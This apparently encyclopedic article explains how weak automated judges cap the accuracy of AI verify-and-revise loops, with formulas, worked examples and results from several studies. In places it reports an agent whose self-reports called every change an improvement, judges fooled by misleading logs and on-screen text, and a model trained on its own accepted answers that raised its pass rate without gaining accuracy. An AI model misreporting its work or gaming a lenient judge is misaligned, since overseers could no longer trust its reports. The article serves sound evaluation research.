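# Evaluator ceilings in verify-and-revise loops: how a weak automated judge limits self-correction by AI agents

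## How a verify-and-revise loop works

A verify-and-revise loop is a procedure for improving an AI system's answer before anyone receives it. A model drafts an answer, an automated judge checks it, and a reviser rewrites it only if the judge rejects it. The judge then checks each new version until it accepts one or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, use such loops when they write code, solve mathematical problems or operate other software. The judge is usually a large language model, and the reviser is often the same model that wrote the draft.

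*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) formally describes a loop in which the system receives a score and feedback each round, while the draft's true label, correct or incorrect, stays hidden. If the judge accepts a wrong draft, the loop ends and even a perfect reviser cannot correct it. The judge's errors therefore limit the loop's final accuracy. The loop's evaluator ceiling is the highest final accuracy possible with a given judge, however good the reviser.

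### One round, from draft to stop

In the Game of 24, for example, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used the puzzle to test loops in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judged its own answers. If the numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6, the model might draft 1 + 1 + 4 + 6. The judge returns a verdict (reject) and feedback (the expression makes 12, not 24). The program that runs the loop copies the failed attempt and the feedback into a new prompt, and the reviser answers 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. The judge now gets 24 and accepts, and the loop returns that answer.

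A loop normally stops when the evaluator accepts a draft. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two other reasons to stop: an exhausted budget of steps, tokens or time, and stagnation, meaning several steps without progress. Systems differ in what they return when the budget runs out. The instructions in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) set a default cap of five attempts, after which the agent must report the task as incomplete. The loop analysed in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead returns its current draft.

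The accept rule has two common forms. In the Game of 24 loop, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. In other loops it gives a score, which the system compares with a threshold. In *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how language models write long texts, each model scored its own sections from 1 to 10. Sections that scored 8.0 or higher counted as completed, and the rest needed revision. Because the threshold turns every score into an accept or a reject, the same error rates describe both forms. With a score, though, the designer can make the judge stricter or more lenient by changing the threshold.

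### The judge's two jobs

A judge decides whether to revise and tells the reviser what to change. It can do one well and the other badly. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it rejected some answers whose value it had calculated correctly.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of testing and reflection separately. Its agent wrote a program, ran it against tests it had also written, and, if a test failed, wrote a short reflection on the failure before trying again. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%. Without the reflection, the score stayed at 60%. Without the tests, it fell to 52%, because the agent had no test results to show when it should leave a program alone. A difference of eight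 points is only four programs, so the effect sizes are rough.

Bad feedback can make a revision fail even when the decision to revise was right. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) examined 35 cases in which their loop had failed to improve a draft. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%. How much detail the reviser needs depends on the task. Stechly and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a checking program that never erred. In graph colouring (giving linked points different colours), GPT-4 solved 38% of problems when told only that an answer was wrong and 37% when told the first mistake. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, it solved 60% when told only that an answer was wrong and 87% when told the first mistake.

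### The error rates, on 100 drafts

Take 100 first drafts, 80 of them correct, and a judge that accepts 90. There are four possible combinations of draft and verdict:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | 76 (sound draft kept) | 4 (false alarm) | 80 |
| Wrong draft | 14 (missed error) | 6 (caught error) | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false-accept rate, FA, is the share of wrong drafts that the judge accepts, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false-reject rate, FR, is the share of correct drafts that it rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Discrimination, J, known in statistics as Youden's J, is 1 − FA − FR, which here gives 1 − 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.25. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepted nine drafts in ten at random would have an FA of 0.9 and an FR of 0.1, so its J would be 0, because its verdicts would carry no information about which drafts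 are correct.

The trigger rate is the share of first drafts that the judge sends back, here 10 of 100. If q is the share of first drafts that are correct, then

trigger rate = q × FR + (1 − q) × (1 − FA) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

Two more rates describe the reviser. The repair rate, R, is the chance that revising a wrong draft makes it correct, and the damage rate, D, is the chance that revising a correct draft makes it wrong. Suppose the reviser fixes 3 of the 6 wrong drafts it receives (R = 50%) and spoils 1 of the 4 correct ones (D = 25%). After one round, 82 drafts are correct, made up of 76 that were never revised, 3 that were wrongly flagged but stayed correct after revision, and 3 that were repaired, while the 14 wrong drafts that the evaluator missed are still wrong.

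Wu and colleagues modeled the loop using the same four quantities, FA, FR, R and D. They assumed that each stays constant over a short stretch of rounds and that repeated verdicts on one draft are independent. Both assumptions are simplifications, because a judge may err more often on hard drafts than on easy ones and may repeat the same mistake when it evaluates a draft again.

Anyone using published error rates in such a model needs to check the denominator first. Shinn and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 16.3% for their agent's tests on MBPP, a collection of Python exercises. The loop lowered accuracy there from 80.1% to 77.1%. The 16.3% is the share of *passed* programs that were wrong. The corresponding number in the table above is 14 of 90, or 15.6%, for a judge whose FA is 70%. If the published rates describe first drafts, about 80% of which were right, they imply that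 the tests passed roughly two thirds of the wrong programs.

### Procedures that resemble the loop

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several independent drafts and a judge picks one. A poor judge may pick a wrong draft, but it can't make a correct draft wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that a loop keeps rewriting the same candidate, so each round starts from the previous round's output. With an infallible checker, the two methods can perform similarly. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated each graph-colouring question up to 15 times, stopping when the checker accepted an answer. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems this way, compared with 38% when it received pass-or-fail feedback.

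Other systems revise a fixed number of times regardless of the judge's verdict, or have no judge at all, so revision can spoil any correct draft. With R at 50% and D at 25%, revising all 100 drafts in the example would repair 10 and spoil 20, leaving 70 correct instead of 82. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) compared revising every answer with revising only selected ones on 29 openly available models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.8% of the yes-or-no reading questions in the BoolQ benchmark correctly at first and 72.3% after revising every answer. When a trained classifier chose which answers to revise, accuracy reached 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the classifier made little difference: accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% with every answer revised and to 43.6% with the classifier. Most of that model's first answers were wrong,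 so revision had few correct ones to spoil. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every test was independent of the training data.

A judge may also score a finished system, as when researchers use a language model to grade benchmark answers. The judge's errors then distort the published score but don't change the answers. *RAVEL* uses judges in both roles. The model under test judged its own sections during writing, and GPT-5.2 graded models' work for the published results.

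### The first loops and the first doubts

Researchers had already trained models to revise text, but two papers from March 2023 made the prompted loop popular. *Self-Refine* used a single model with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and revision. It stopped when the feedback contained a stop signal or after a set number of rounds, at most four. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, many of them about style or preference, such as making a reply more engaging. *Reflexion* used separate components for drafting, evaluation and reflection, and raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 80% to 91%.

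In mathematics, *Self-Refine* raised ChatGPT's accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.0%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers amounted to "everything looks good", although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. Even if every objection had been to a wrong answer, the feedback would have missed about three quarters of the errors. The gain rose above five points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

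In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) defined intrinsic self-correction as revision that relies on the model alone, with no outside feedback. They found that some earlier gains had depended on the answer key. *Reflexion*, for instance, had checked its answers to factual questions against the reference answers after each trial. When Huang, Chen and colleagues used the key to decide when to stop revising, GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, two rounds of self-correction lowered it to 89.0%. Their procedure put every answer through a review and a second attempt, so the model could keep an answer only by repeating it. This is closer to revising for a fixed number of rounds than to a loop in which a separate verdict determines whether to revise.

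They also questioned whether some comparisons were fair. One *Self-Refine* task asked for text that used a long list of concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without revision, and adding the revision steps lowered the score to 75.1%. Extra rounds also require more model calls, which a simpler method might use better. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

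Stechly and colleagues tested a loop with an explicit verdict, for up to 15 rounds, on tasks where a program could check whether a solution was correct. They also measured the judge's performance on 4,100 proposed solutions in the Game of 24 and 500 in each of the other tasks. J in the table below is calculated from the rates they measured. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with disguised names for objects and actions.

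| Task | FA | FR | J | One draft, no loop | GPT-4 as judge | Infallible checker, pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.69 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | −0.02 | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 0.66 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 0.02 | 4% | 0% | 10% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the judge rejected nearly every answer, right or wrong, so the loop discarded correct answers until time ran out. Blocksworld was the only task in which the loop with GPT-4 as judge beat a single draft. The Game of 24 result is harder to interpret. J was as high as in Blocksworld, but the loop scored two points below a single draft, a difference of only two puzzles out of 100.

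### What later work has changed

These results come from GPT-4 and older models. In a survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) read them as findings about particular models, prompts and tasks, and newer experiments support that reading. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on six benchmarks and found a significant gain on every benchmark with the models pooled. The gains were largest where a solution is easy to check. On SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tests, its score fell from 27.8% to 26.5%. The models took a second pass at every answer, so these experiments are better evidence about revisers than about judges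 that can stop a loop.

The judge has become more elaborate. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model draft a proof and improve it once, then had a verifier list critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional step removed mistaken complaints from the list before revision. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the pipeline accepts a proof after five clean verifications, gives up after ten failures in a row, and runs for at most 30 iterations. With any of three models, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of 32 drafts, although nobody equalized the compute used by the two methods.

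Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which also consists of a generator, a verifier and a reviser, has since applied the design to research mathematics. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it solved six of the ten research problems in the FirstProof benchmark. Loops can therefore work on reasoning tasks with strong models and a demanding judge, but it is less clear from these successes how good the judge has to be. Huang and Yang thought their verifier seldom missed a critical error, but did not measure its error rates.

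## Why missed errors limit what the loop can achieve

Three premises are enough to calculate a loop's evaluator ceiling:

- The loop ends when the judge accepts a draft.
- The loop returns the accepted draft unchanged.
- The judge accepts a share FA of the wrong first drafts.

The loop in *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) writes database queries about road crashes. It is typical in that it runs until a result passes or it reaches its limit on rounds.

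### The limit set by the first verdict

If q is again the share of first drafts that are correct, the loop stops at once and returns a wrong answer on a fraction (1 − q) × FA of all tasks. Therefore

final accuracy ≤ 1 − (1 − q) × FA.

If q = 0.8 on 100 tasks and the judge's FA is 0.6, the judge accepts 12 of the 20 wrong first drafts. At most 88 answers can then end up correct, so the ceiling is 0.88.

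The false-reject rate, repair rate, damage rate and number of rounds do not appear in the formula. They affect how close the loop comes to the ceiling, but they can't raise it. The formula also holds without the assumptions of constant rates and independent verdicts that Wu and colleagues made in their model. FA is the average over all the first drafts the judge receives, both easy and hard.

By the same formula, the loop can reach a target accuracy only if FA is no higher than (1 − target) / (1 − q). If 80% of first drafts are correct, reaching 95% requires a judge that misses at most a quarter of the errors. To reach 99%, the judge can miss at most one error in twenty.

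FA depends on the drafts as well as on the judge. In tests on three sets of programming problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that verifiers accept a larger share of wrong programs from more capable models. (For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar attributes this to the calibration of the threshold.) A more capable model can therefore reduce how much revision can add. Suppose a new model raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, but its subtler mistakes raise FA from 0.6 to 0.8. The ceiling rises from 0.88 to 0.92, but the most that revision can add falls from eight points to two.

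At the extreme, FA is 1 and the ceiling equals the accuracy of the first drafts. An example is the baseline judge in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), which relied on the agent's own report. The agent called every change an improvement, so the judge in effect accepted everything.

### Why loops usually end below the limit

To reach the ceiling, the loop must repair every wrong draft the judge catches. But a revised draft may still be wrong, and the judge may accept it.

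The simplest case has no false alarms and no damage, and the judge's errors are fresh each round: it misses a wrong draft with probability FA whatever it decided before. Let x be the share of wrong first drafts that the loop finally fixes. A wrong draft gets a revision with probability 1 − FA. The revision succeeds with probability R. Otherwise the draft is still wrong and faces the same odds again. So

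x = (1 − FA) × [R + (1 − R)x],

which gives

x = (1 − FA)R / [1 − (1 − FA)(1 − R)].

Suppose FA = 0.6, R = 0.5, and 100 first drafts are wrong. The judge accepts 60 and sends 40 back, and the reviser fixes 20 of those. The judge then accepts 12 of the 20 that are still wrong and sends back eight, of which the reviser fixes four. Later rounds fix about one more, so the loop fixes 25 of the 100 in total, against a limit of 40. If 80% of first drafts were correct, the loop's final accuracy would be 0.85 instead of the 0.88 that the ceiling allows.

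The table gives x for other combinations.

| FA | Limit (1 − FA) | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With a lower false-accept rate (FA), the evaluator sends more wrong drafts to revision and catches more of the revisions that fail. When FA is 0.6 and the revision success rate (R) is 0.5, the loop fixes 25% of wrong drafts. A perfect reviser would raise that share to only 40%, while cutting FA to 0.2 and leaving R at 0.5 would raise it to 67%.

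A real loop may come closer to the limit than the formula predicts if the judge keeps rejecting a flaw it has caught once, or fall further short if a revision hides a flaw without removing it. Using a single value of R probably also overstates what the loop can achieve, since some problems resist every attempt. In Iyengar's example from independent sampling, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Using the success rate measured for each problem lowers that figure to 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

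### Related limits and the name

A similar limit applies to resampling, in which the model replaces each rejected draft with a new one written from scratch. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states that with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers converges to the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar calls this the "precision ceiling" and credits Stroebl and colleagues (2024) with showing earlier that imperfect unit tests limit what resampling can achieve.

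The two limits are closely related. With q = 0.8, FA = 0.6 and no false alarms, precision is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.12), or 0.87. The multi-round formula also gives 0.87 if R is 0.8, which is the value R would have if each revision were a fresh draft. A reviser that uses feedback well enough to do better than a fresh draft can exceed 0.87, but not 0.88.

The phrase "evaluator ceiling" has no traceable first use as a technical term, and here it simply describes the limit derived above. Writers on self-improving agents, which edit their own code and keep the changes that score better, have used similar words in a different sense. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes an "evaluation ceiling" that agents hit once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. Another Cambridge article, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), likewise treats the test that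 scores such an agent as the limit on how good it can become. That ceiling appears after many rounds, whereas the limit in a verify-and-revise loop applies from the first verdict. *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (2026) defines a "generator ceiling" as the highest score a model could reach under a given assessor with the best possible prompts and an unlimited budget. This ceiling describes the limits of the writer, so a loop can run into both it and the evaluator ceiling.

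### The ceiling in a video-repair loop

*Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) compared the ceiling with results from a simulated loop that repairs AI-generated video. Each request named two actions, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it, and the judge had to decide whether the second one happened. The loop started from 36 clips that Xu had labelled as failures because the second action was missing. Since every first draft was wrong, q was 0 and the ceiling was 1 − FA.

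The judge was an open-weight model from the Qwen3-VL family, with either 8 or 32 billion parameters. Ordinarily, it received frames from the clip, any narration, and a log of the agent's work. At the start, the log contained only the request, the plan and a line recording that the call to the video generator had succeeded, with no claim that anyone had checked the clip. After a rejection, the agent had up to four rounds to fix the problem. It could regenerate the clip, which drew another labelled clip for the same request, with an 85% chance that the new clip showed the action. It could also add narration, or run the judge again and log the verdict, but neither changed the frames.

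| Judge | What the judge saw | FA on the first clips | Ceiling | Best observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames, log and narration | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Frames only | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames, log and narration | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | The same, plus the 8B model's verdict in the log | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Frames only | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

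The best result equalled the ceiling in all five rows, which shows that the judge was the only real obstacle. With an 85% chance of success per attempt and four rounds, regeneration repaired nearly everything the judge rejected. The match is not independent evidence for the formula, because no result could have exceeded the ceiling, a limit Xu calls "an accounting identity".

Xu tried four repair policies with the 8B judge and the log. Three ended with the judge passing every clip, although only 28% were correct, so the errors were invisible from inside the loop. One of the three policies was a language model agent that chose its own actions. It chose to regenerate in all 13 of its decisions and made no attempt to persuade the judge. The judge had already accepted 26 of the 36 failures before the agent could act.

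Other runs ended below their ceilings. With the 8B judge seeing only frames, a policy that tried the cheapest actions first reached 0.69 against a ceiling of 0.86. The judge accepted no more failures after the first verdict, so the policy fell short because it used up its rounds on actions that didn't change the picture. Another policy tried each action and kept the result that the judge scored highest, with a penalty for cost. With the 32B judge and the log, it reached 0.69 against a ceiling of 0.75 because the judge accepted two more failures in later rounds.

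Xu writes that always regenerating reaches the ceiling given enough rounds, but this also requires the judge to reject every failed clip in later rounds. With R = 0.85 and fresh errors, the multi-round formula predicts a result at most about one clip below the ceiling in each row. A sample of 36 is too small to reveal such a gap.

The sample also leaves the rates uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the 0.28 rate runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.44, and the difference between 0.86 and 0.92 is two clips. Xu labelled the clips, tested only one family of judges in the loop, and simulated the repairs by drawing from a stock of existing clips instead of running a deployed system.

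### How the log misled the judge

In a separate test, Xu held the frames fixed and changed only the accompanying text. Of the 109 clips, 50 showed the second action and 59 did not. Unlike the log in the loop, the supporting log also included a statement that an automatic check had found the action. The contradicting log listed a different action.

| Judge | Failures accepted, no text | Failures accepted, supporting log | Same log, judge told to use only the frames | Correct clips accepted, contradicting log |
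|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 78% | 63% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19% | 90% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7% | 83% | 41% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 14% | 12% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 9% | 6% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 88% |

A success status means that the video generator returned a file. The status is the same whether the woman drinks from the mug or only holds it, so it can't help a judge tell the two clips apart, but it can make the judge more likely to accept both. With the supporting log, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted every correct clip, up from 96%, but its discrimination, J, fell from 0.77 to 0.10.

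The plain log in the loop misled the 32B judge much less than an explicit claim did. The judge accepted 25% of failures when the log held only the plan and the success status. It accepted 69% when Xu added the 8B model's verdict to the log, as a system might if it ran a low-compute check before the final one. Xu estimates that the larger model followed the smaller one's mistaken passes 92% of the time.

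Xu argues that the log decides the verdict when the frames are ambiguous. This fits the results for supporting logs in a control test on real recordings. When the log named an action that was clearly not the one on screen, false accepts rose by at most 20 percentage points. But Xu's explanation doesn't account for contradicting logs, which cut the acceptance of correct clips on the same recordings from 80–89% to 10–21%, even though the frames were clear.

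The closed frontier models' results barely changed. Better vision can't explain this, because without any text they made about as many errors as Qwen3-VL-8B. Xu conjectures that the difference lies in training, and that the open-weight models may have learned from records of agents at work that tool output is reliable, but did not test this. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 109 clips, but Claude Opus 5 judged only 26. Ten of those were failures, so its 10% represents one clip. None of the closed models served as the judge in the repair loop.

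### Showing the judge only relevant evidence

Telling the open-weight judges to ignore the log helped only partly, so Xu removed the log from judgments about the picture. Under what Xu calls "least-privilege judging", each requirement has a label for the type of evidence that can settle it. The judge sees only the frames for a requirement about the picture, and only the log for a requirement about the process, such as whether the agent wrote a plan before generating the clip.

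In the repair loop, this cut the 8B judge's FA from 0.72 to 0.14 and the 32B judge's from 0.25 to 0.08. If 80% of first clips were correct, the 8B judge's lower FA would raise the ceiling from 0.86 to 0.97. The average cost per episode with that judge tripled, because the agent now regenerated the failed clips that the judge had previously passed. On four requirements about process, the 8B judge was 89% to 100% accurate from the log alone, about the same as when it also had the frames.

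Text inside the picture needs separate treatment. When Xu printed a false subtitle on the frames, the 8B judge accepted 50% of failures. Detecting and blurring the text brought this back to 14%. Asking the judge to describe the frames first and decide from the description worked less well. The judge accepted 28% of failures, and its acceptance of correct clips fell from 97% to 77%. Blurring can't help when the misleading text is part of the scene, such as a whiteboard with the plan written on it.

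Removing evidence helps only when the evidence is irrelevant to the requirement. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), when judges lacked material that the work they were judging had to follow, a repair loop ended below where it started on two of three sets of tasks. Tests and tools can also give a judge better evidence.

### Loops that depart from the premises

Revising every draft, whatever the verdict, avoids the ceiling but risks spoiling correct drafts. After one round of forced revision, accuracy is q(1 − D) + (1 − q)R. With q = 0.8 and R = 0.5, this exceeds the ceiling of 0.88 only if the reviser spoils fewer than 2.5% of correct drafts (D < 0.025). It exceeds the 0.85 predicted by the multi-round formula only if D is below 6.25%.

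Some revisers are far less careful than that. In 500 runs under stress conditions, Wu and colleagues found that one round of repair cut the share of valid plans from 70% to 25%. In 55% of the runs, a correct plan became an incorrect one. Yet unguided revision can still work better than revision guided by a bad enough judge. On instruction-following tasks in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the loop with an uninformed judge did worse than one that gave the reviser no report, and the loss grew with each round.

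Another way to catch missed errors is to audit accepted drafts and send back those that fail. This in effect makes the judge stricter, since a draft must now pass both checks. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves that adding a model judge to a fixed test in this way can't raise the false-accept rate, though it can raise the false-reject rate. If passing either check were enough, adding the judge could raise the false-accept rate but not the false-reject rate.

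An audit raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. If a share s of the wrong drafts accepted by the first judge also pass the audit, the ceiling becomes 1 − (1 − q) × FA × s. In the example with q = 0.8 and FA = 0.6, an audit that catches half of the missed errors raises the ceiling from 0.88 to 0.94, while one that catches a tenth of them raises it only to 0.89. The weaker result is plausible because judges often miss the same errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, got past at least six of eight language-model judges. A later check that reads an earlier verdict may also just repeat it, as Xu's 32B judge shows.

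Little is known about how many accepted errors an audit would find in practice. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which reviews AI agents for the physical world, found no study of how many program changes accepted by a complete loop then fail an independent check. It does cite SEAR, a system in which a verifier's false accepts entered the agent's memory. Once in memory, such an error can affect later tasks as well as the one on which the judge missed it.

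A judge may also give different verdicts on the same draft from one run to the next. If the loop asks for one verdict per draft, this does not change the ceiling, because FA is then the average chance that a wrong draft passes. Asking for several verdicts can change it, depending on how the errors arise. If a judge with an FA of 60% always accepts the same 60% of wrong drafts, repeating the question changes nothing. But suppose every wrong draft has a 60% chance of passing each time. If one rejection in three verdicts triggers revision, FA falls to 0.6³, or 22%, although the loop will also send back more correct drafts. If the majority of three verdicts decides, FA rises to 65%, and it approaches 100% as the number of votes grows.

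Real judges show both patterns. Wu and colleagues describe a judge that voted eight times on a correct solution to a school arithmetic problem and accepted it four times. The loop treated this as a rejection, and the revision made the answer wrong. In *Reels-RSI* (2026), where an agent revised its own instructions for making explainer videos, one judge compared old and new videos on eight topics. It preferred the new video on all eight, and did so again in each of three repeats. Two other judges disagreed on some topics. On one topic, only the original judge preferred the new video, and it voted for that video only when it was in second position. This suggests a bias that rerunning the same judge would not remove.

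## Loops that never start because the judge passes almost everything

A loop is inactive when its judge accepts nearly every draft, including wrong ones, so revision almost never runs. FA is then close to 1, which puts the ceiling barely above first-draft accuracy. The loop still runs the judge on every task, and users may assume that this check has improved the answers when in practice they are getting the first drafts.

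A high pass rate and few revisions can result from either a lenient judge or good drafts. The table compares a real judge, tested on a system called CrashDB-QA+ that answers questions about road crashes, with an invented judge that receives better drafts. Each judges 297 drafts.

| | Checklist judge, CrashDB-QA+ | Invented judge, better drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first drafts | 55 | 5 |
| Wrong drafts sent back | 4 | 4 |
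| Correct drafts sent back | 3 | 3 |
| Pass rate | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 51 | 1 |
| FA | 93% | 20% |

Both judges send back four real errors and three sound drafts, so reading the rejected drafts would not show which judge is better. The judges differ only in the 290 drafts they accept, which the loop never looks at again. An outside estimate of first-draft accuracy can help tell them apart. If a fifth of drafts are wrong and the judge sends back 2% of all drafts, it must be missing at least nine errors in ten.

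The pass rate is a poor guide to quality even when it is not close to 100%. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives how far it departs from the true accuracy. In the notation used here,

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − q) × FA − q × FR.

Missed errors raise the pass rate and false alarms lower it, so the two can cancel out. If 80% of drafts are correct and a judge accepts 80% of them at random, the pass rate matches the share of correct drafts even though the verdicts carry no information about which drafts are correct.

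Zhou also showed that a pass rate can rise without any gain in accuracy. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, answered school arithmetic problems from GSM8K without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was then trained to produce more answers like the ones it had accepted. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge became no more lenient. A verify-and-revise loop does not retrain its writer, so the effect may not be as strong there.

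### Three judges on the same crash queries

*From Questions to Queries to Insights*, a paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures both the judge's verdicts and the results of the loop around it in a system called CrashDB-QA+. The system answers questions about 4.4 million Wisconsin crash records. A language model turns each question into a database query in SQL, and a program checks that the query is valid before the database runs it. The judge then receives the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result, and assesses whether the query is relevant, adds up the right things, filters the right records and answers the whole question.

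Validity checks can't determine whether a query is correct, because a wrong query often runs without errors. One test question was how many pedestrian crashes happened in each season in Milwaukee County in 2023. The model's query selected the right crashes but counted them by month, so it returned twelve plausible numbers instead of four.

The team tested the loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model specialised in code. Without the loop, the model answered 242 of 300 questions correctly (80.7%). Of the 58 failures, three were queries that would not run and 55 were queries that returned a wrong result. The team then applied three judge designs to the recorded results of the 297 queries that ran. The table gives the resulting counts, with the discrimination and ceiling calculated from them.

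| Judge | Wrong results accepted (of 55) | Correct results rejected (of 242) | FA | FR | J | Sent back | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 | 17 | 60% | 7% | 0.33 | 39 | 88.9% |
| With the data dictionary | 31 | 14 | 56% | 6% | 0.38 | 38 | 89.6% |
| With an evidence checklist | 51 | 3 | 93% | 1% | 0.06 | 7 | 82.8% |

The ceilings apply to the 297 queries that ran, of which 81.5% were correct from the start. The original judge passes 33 wrong results on the first check, so at most 264 can end up correct.

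Only the checklist judge would make the loop inactive in the strict sense, because it accepted almost everything. Its prompt asked for a more elaborate assessment, with each item linked to evidence. Even a flawless reviser could have added at most four correct answers. The team replayed this judge's verdicts but did not run it in a full loop, and they did not establish why the checklist encouraged acceptance.

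The original judge sent back about one result in eight, so its loop did run. It just didn't run on most of the errors.

### Why the loop fell far short of its ceiling

The team then ran the whole workflow on all 300 questions, with up to three attempts each. "Repairs" are answers that were wrong without the loop and right with it, and "regressions" are the reverse.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Repairs | Regressions |
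|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 80.7% | – | – |
| Fixed rules as the judge | 81.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Original judge | 80.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Original judge, fixed rules, and a vote among five queries | 75.0% | 6 | 23 |
| Judge with the data dictionary | 83.0% | 8 | 1 |
| The same judge, with more evidence for the reviser | 83.7% | 10 | 1 |

With the original judge, the loop returned 242 correct answers, the same number as the workflow without the loop. The ceiling allowed at least 22 more, so missed errors explain only part of the failure. If the judge caught the same 22 errors in the full run as in the replay, the reviser fixed 2 of them and left 20 wrong.

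One reason may be that the reviser in this configuration received none of the rows that the failed query had returned. It had only the query, the judge's critique and a suggested correction. The critique can also be misleading if the judge doesn't know what the columns mean.

The data dictionary, the agency's list of what each field means, seems to have helped mainly with that second problem. It raised the number of detected errors from 22 to 24. At the old success rate of two repairs in 22, the two extra detections would have added about a fifth of one repair, but the loop made six more, for a total of eight. The most likely explanation is that the dictionary improved the critique more than the verdict. For instance, the column BIKEFLAG marks crashes involving bicycles, while CYCLFLAG marks motorcycles. A judge that has both definitions can object to a motorcycle query that uses the wrong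 column and name the right one. Two of the eight repairs switched motorcycle queries to CYCLFLAG.

The last configuration gave the reviser the shape of the result, its first rows, the relevant column definitions, a pattern for fixing the query and a list of earlier attempts. Some of the additional repairs fixed queries that had returned a single figure instead of a breakdown, an error that is obvious once the result is visible. But the increase from 83.0% to 83.7% is a difference of only two answers, and the team does not claim it is significant. This configuration also changed which attempt the loop returned when none passed, so the added evidence may not explain the whole increase.

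These explanations rest on comparing replays with full runs, which measure different things. In a replay, the judge gives one verdict on each recorded first draft. In a full run, it also judges the revised queries, where it may accept a failed repair or reject a successful one, and its critiques shape the drafts it sees next. The judge with the dictionary rejected 38 results in the replay, while 43 questions went through further attempts in the full run with the extra evidence. "Two repairs in 22" is therefore a rough ratio, not a measured repair rate.

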